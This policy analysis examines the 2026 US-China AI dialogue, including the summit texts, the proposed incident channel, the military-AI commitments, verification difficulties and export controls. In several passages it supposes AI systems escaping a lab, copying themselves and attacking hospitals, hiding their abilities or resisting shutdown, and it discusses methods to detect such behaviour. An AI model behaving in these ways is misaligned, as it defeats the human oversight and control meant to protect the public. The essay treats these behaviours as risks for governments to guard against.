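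China's commerce ministry counts this meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Unlike in Geneva, finance and trade officials led the talks, which gave AI a place in a process that meets regularly and has the leaders' attention. But those officials are not the people who would investigate a model that escaped human control, and AI had to share meeting time with tariffs and soybeans.

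When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards that day. Their agreement was closer to Trump's position, since it set up two channels for talks but no limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

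### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key sentences from both side by side, and they match almost word for word except in a few places.

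| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |

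The White House's claim about the name is doubtful, because Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence" and state media substituted it for the American term. When Bessent spoke in New York about the dialogue on "superintelligence", the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

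The difference is harmless as long as both names cover the same systems. It could become a problem later, because days after the summit Trump ordered his science adviser to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". If that definition excluded simpler systems, such as drone-steering software, China might classify an accident with one as an "AI incident" when the United States would not.

The governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants the talks to stay bilateral. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that he supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China would like the talks to support a wider system. Its foreign ministry welcomed further talks with the United States while stressing the central role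 of the UN, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

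The exchange on testing would be the most substantial part, but awkward for both governments, because the main American benchmark for hacking ability is classified and China's compulsory tests mostly check the content of a chatbot's answers. The two governments could more easily compare methods for detecting whether a model hides its abilities or resists being shut down, since neither country gains much if the other fails to detect this behavior.

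In the days before the summit, the United States also signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but avoided saying it would harm the summit, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. By some accounts, they made two commitments on AI, the first of which was to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase appears in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, which adds that, by Trump's account, the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Xinhua's account, reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling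 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has no mention of such an agreement. In it, Xi calls for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The evidence for agreed guardrails is therefore thin, and nobody has published what they are.

The second commitment concerns military decisions. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different standards, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xi's remarks on human control, as Xinhua reported them, do not mention the armed forces.

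The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered one decision, and both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen commitment covers far more, including conventional war, but the evidence for it is an American official's summary. It would be much more credible if China's government published the same words.

### What the two governments have not defined

The incident channel has the clearest purpose of anything agreed in 2026, but the public texts leave out most of what officials would need to use it:

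- **What counts as an incident.** It might be a model that escapes from a test, a criminal's AI-assisted attack, a failure in a weapon, or only an event that crosses a border. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither the threshold nor the kind of notification is clear.
- **Who answers.** Neither text names an office. The finance and trade officials who negotiated the channel do not run cyber defence, and the two countries' armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication.
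- **How fast, and with what information.** An alert after a week would be useless against an agent that copies itself within hours.
- **What follows.** The recipient has no stated duty to reply, to help, or to refrain from retaliating while the facts are unclear.

Chinese commentators have raised the same problems. One commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, comes from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It asks which model behaviour would count as serious loss of control, how soon a government should report it, and what should happen if the government fails to do so. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to work on specifics in November. The commentary also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could build trust with China sooner than Washington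 can.

By early December there was no public report that the dialogue had met again. In October Mao Ning would not say when it would meet or who would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's report *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in an article by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If they count that conversation, the dialogue has so far had no sessions of its own at which specialists could settle the questions above.

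### Can rivals cooperate without trust?

Supporters of the talks argue that countries can cooperate against a shared danger without trusting each other. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's laboratory and starts breaking into American hospitals' computer systems. American officials could see that the attack came from China but not whether the government had ordered it. If the Chinese government warned them at once and sent technical details, hospitals could block the agent sooner. The United States would also be less likely to retaliate, so China would have its own reason to send the warning.

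The usual precedent for direct talks is the Cold War hotline, or "red telephone", which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they exchanged messages. They remained enemies and kept building missiles, but the hotline was still useful because both governments considered an accidental war a greater danger than talking to each other.

This reasoning works only if both countries fear the same event and an alert helps the sender more than silence would. Both fear a runaway agent or a pathogen that a terrorist makes with AI, but they don't share every fear about AI. American officials also worry about cyberattacks that use Chinese models they consider dangerous and that they think may involve the Chinese state, while Chinese officials worry about political content that Americans would call free speech.

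The second condition is harder to meet. An alert reveals that a company has lost control of its model, and perhaps how capable that model is. The cryptography flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December illustrate the problem. A government that learns of such a flaw first can protect its own networks and may be able to read those of its rivals, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. An incident channel will therefore work best for accidents the other side would notice anyway, and worst for discoveries that are valuable as long as they stay secret.

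The other side might not believe even a truthful warning, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The sender would have to provide evidence that the other side could check against its own computers, such as records of what the agent did. A channel is also of little use if the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call from the US defence secretary on an existing line.

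How much verification a promise needs depends on what it covers. A country that receives a testing method can run it to see whether it works, so exchanging methods requires almost no trust. Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Compliance with such requirements would be harder to check, because an outsider can see whether a company published a safety report but not whether it ran the tests honestly. Verifying a limit on the size of training runs would require inspectors or monitoring equipment in data centres, because satellites can find a large site and estimate its electricity use but cannot show what its chips are computing.

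The promise about military decisions is the hardest to verify. Whether a drone waits for a human's approval may depend on a software setting that an army could change in minutes, so inspecting the setting in peacetime would not show how the drone would operate in a war. Both countries could still have good reason to keep the promise, since neither wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake. But their restraint would depend on that fear, and each side would have to guess how strongly the other felt it.

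### Do the controls undermine the talks?

Chinese officials have long objected that the United States cannot ask for cooperation on safety while trying to hold back Chinese AI. If Beijing believes American concern about dangerous models is a pretext for keeping China behind, it will suspect every request for information. The complaint took up part of the only meeting, in Geneva.

The events of 2026 weaken the simplest version of this objection. The United States kept chips out of the September talks and tightened the controls on 16 November, and the summit still took place on 19 November. The controls may even have given China a reason to take part. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. So far, however, the talks have not required either country to give anything up, so their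 continuation is weak evidence that a demanding agreement would last.

A subtler and more persuasive version of this argument is that export controls can make agreements harder to verify even if they don't stop the talks. Some proposals for verifying AI agreements would use the chips themselves, which could report their location or record how much computing they do. China's questions to Nvidia about backdoors show that such proposals would be badly received there. And as Chinese companies switch to Huawei's chips, the United States loses information about Chinese AI that it gets as the supplier.

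Talks can also weaken controls. In 2025 the administration linked H20 sales to rare earths and suspended its rule on subsidiaries in return for Chinese concessions. If the United States bargains over access to chips in trade negotiations, it is harder to persuade Japan or the Netherlands that keeping them from China is a matter of security. Greer's refusal in September to discuss chips was more consistent with the security argument, provided that the administration keeps refusing.

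### Japan and the EU outside the agreements

This rivalry also harms Japan and the EU, which take no part in the negotiations. Their equipment makers lose sales in China, and their manufacturers suffer when China retaliates. The rare earth export licences that China introduced in April 2025 applied to every country, not just the United States. Within weeks, Suzuki stopped producing its Swift car in Japan, and some European suppliers closed production lines.

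A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed how quickly the effects of export controls can spread. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips, which carmakers use in large numbers. On 29 September 2025 the United States issued its rule on subsidiaries, which would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers over the company, citing serious management failings. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut production in North America. Supplies resumed largely because Trump and Xi reached a truce, which the Dutch and Japanese had not helped negotiate.

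The talks on AI safety could help Japan and the EU. An escaped AI agent would threaten hospitals outside the United States too, and a Chinese warning to the United States might lead to a fix that protects everyone. But the published texts do not provide for passing such a warning on to other governments. To receive it, Japan would depend on its alliance with the United States, and the EU on the goodwill of an administration that dislikes its AI law. The EU's AI Office can demand incident reports from companies that sell models in Europe, but it cannot require governments to disclose what they tell each other.

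The United States and China could also set standards that others end up using. If American and Chinese officials agree on what counts as a serious incident, their companies will probably organise their internal reporting around that definition, and a different one in the EU or Japan will seem like an extra burden. Japan and the EU therefore have a reason to offer their own definitions first. The EU already has legal categories and deadlines for reporting, which are more precise than anything the United States and China have published.
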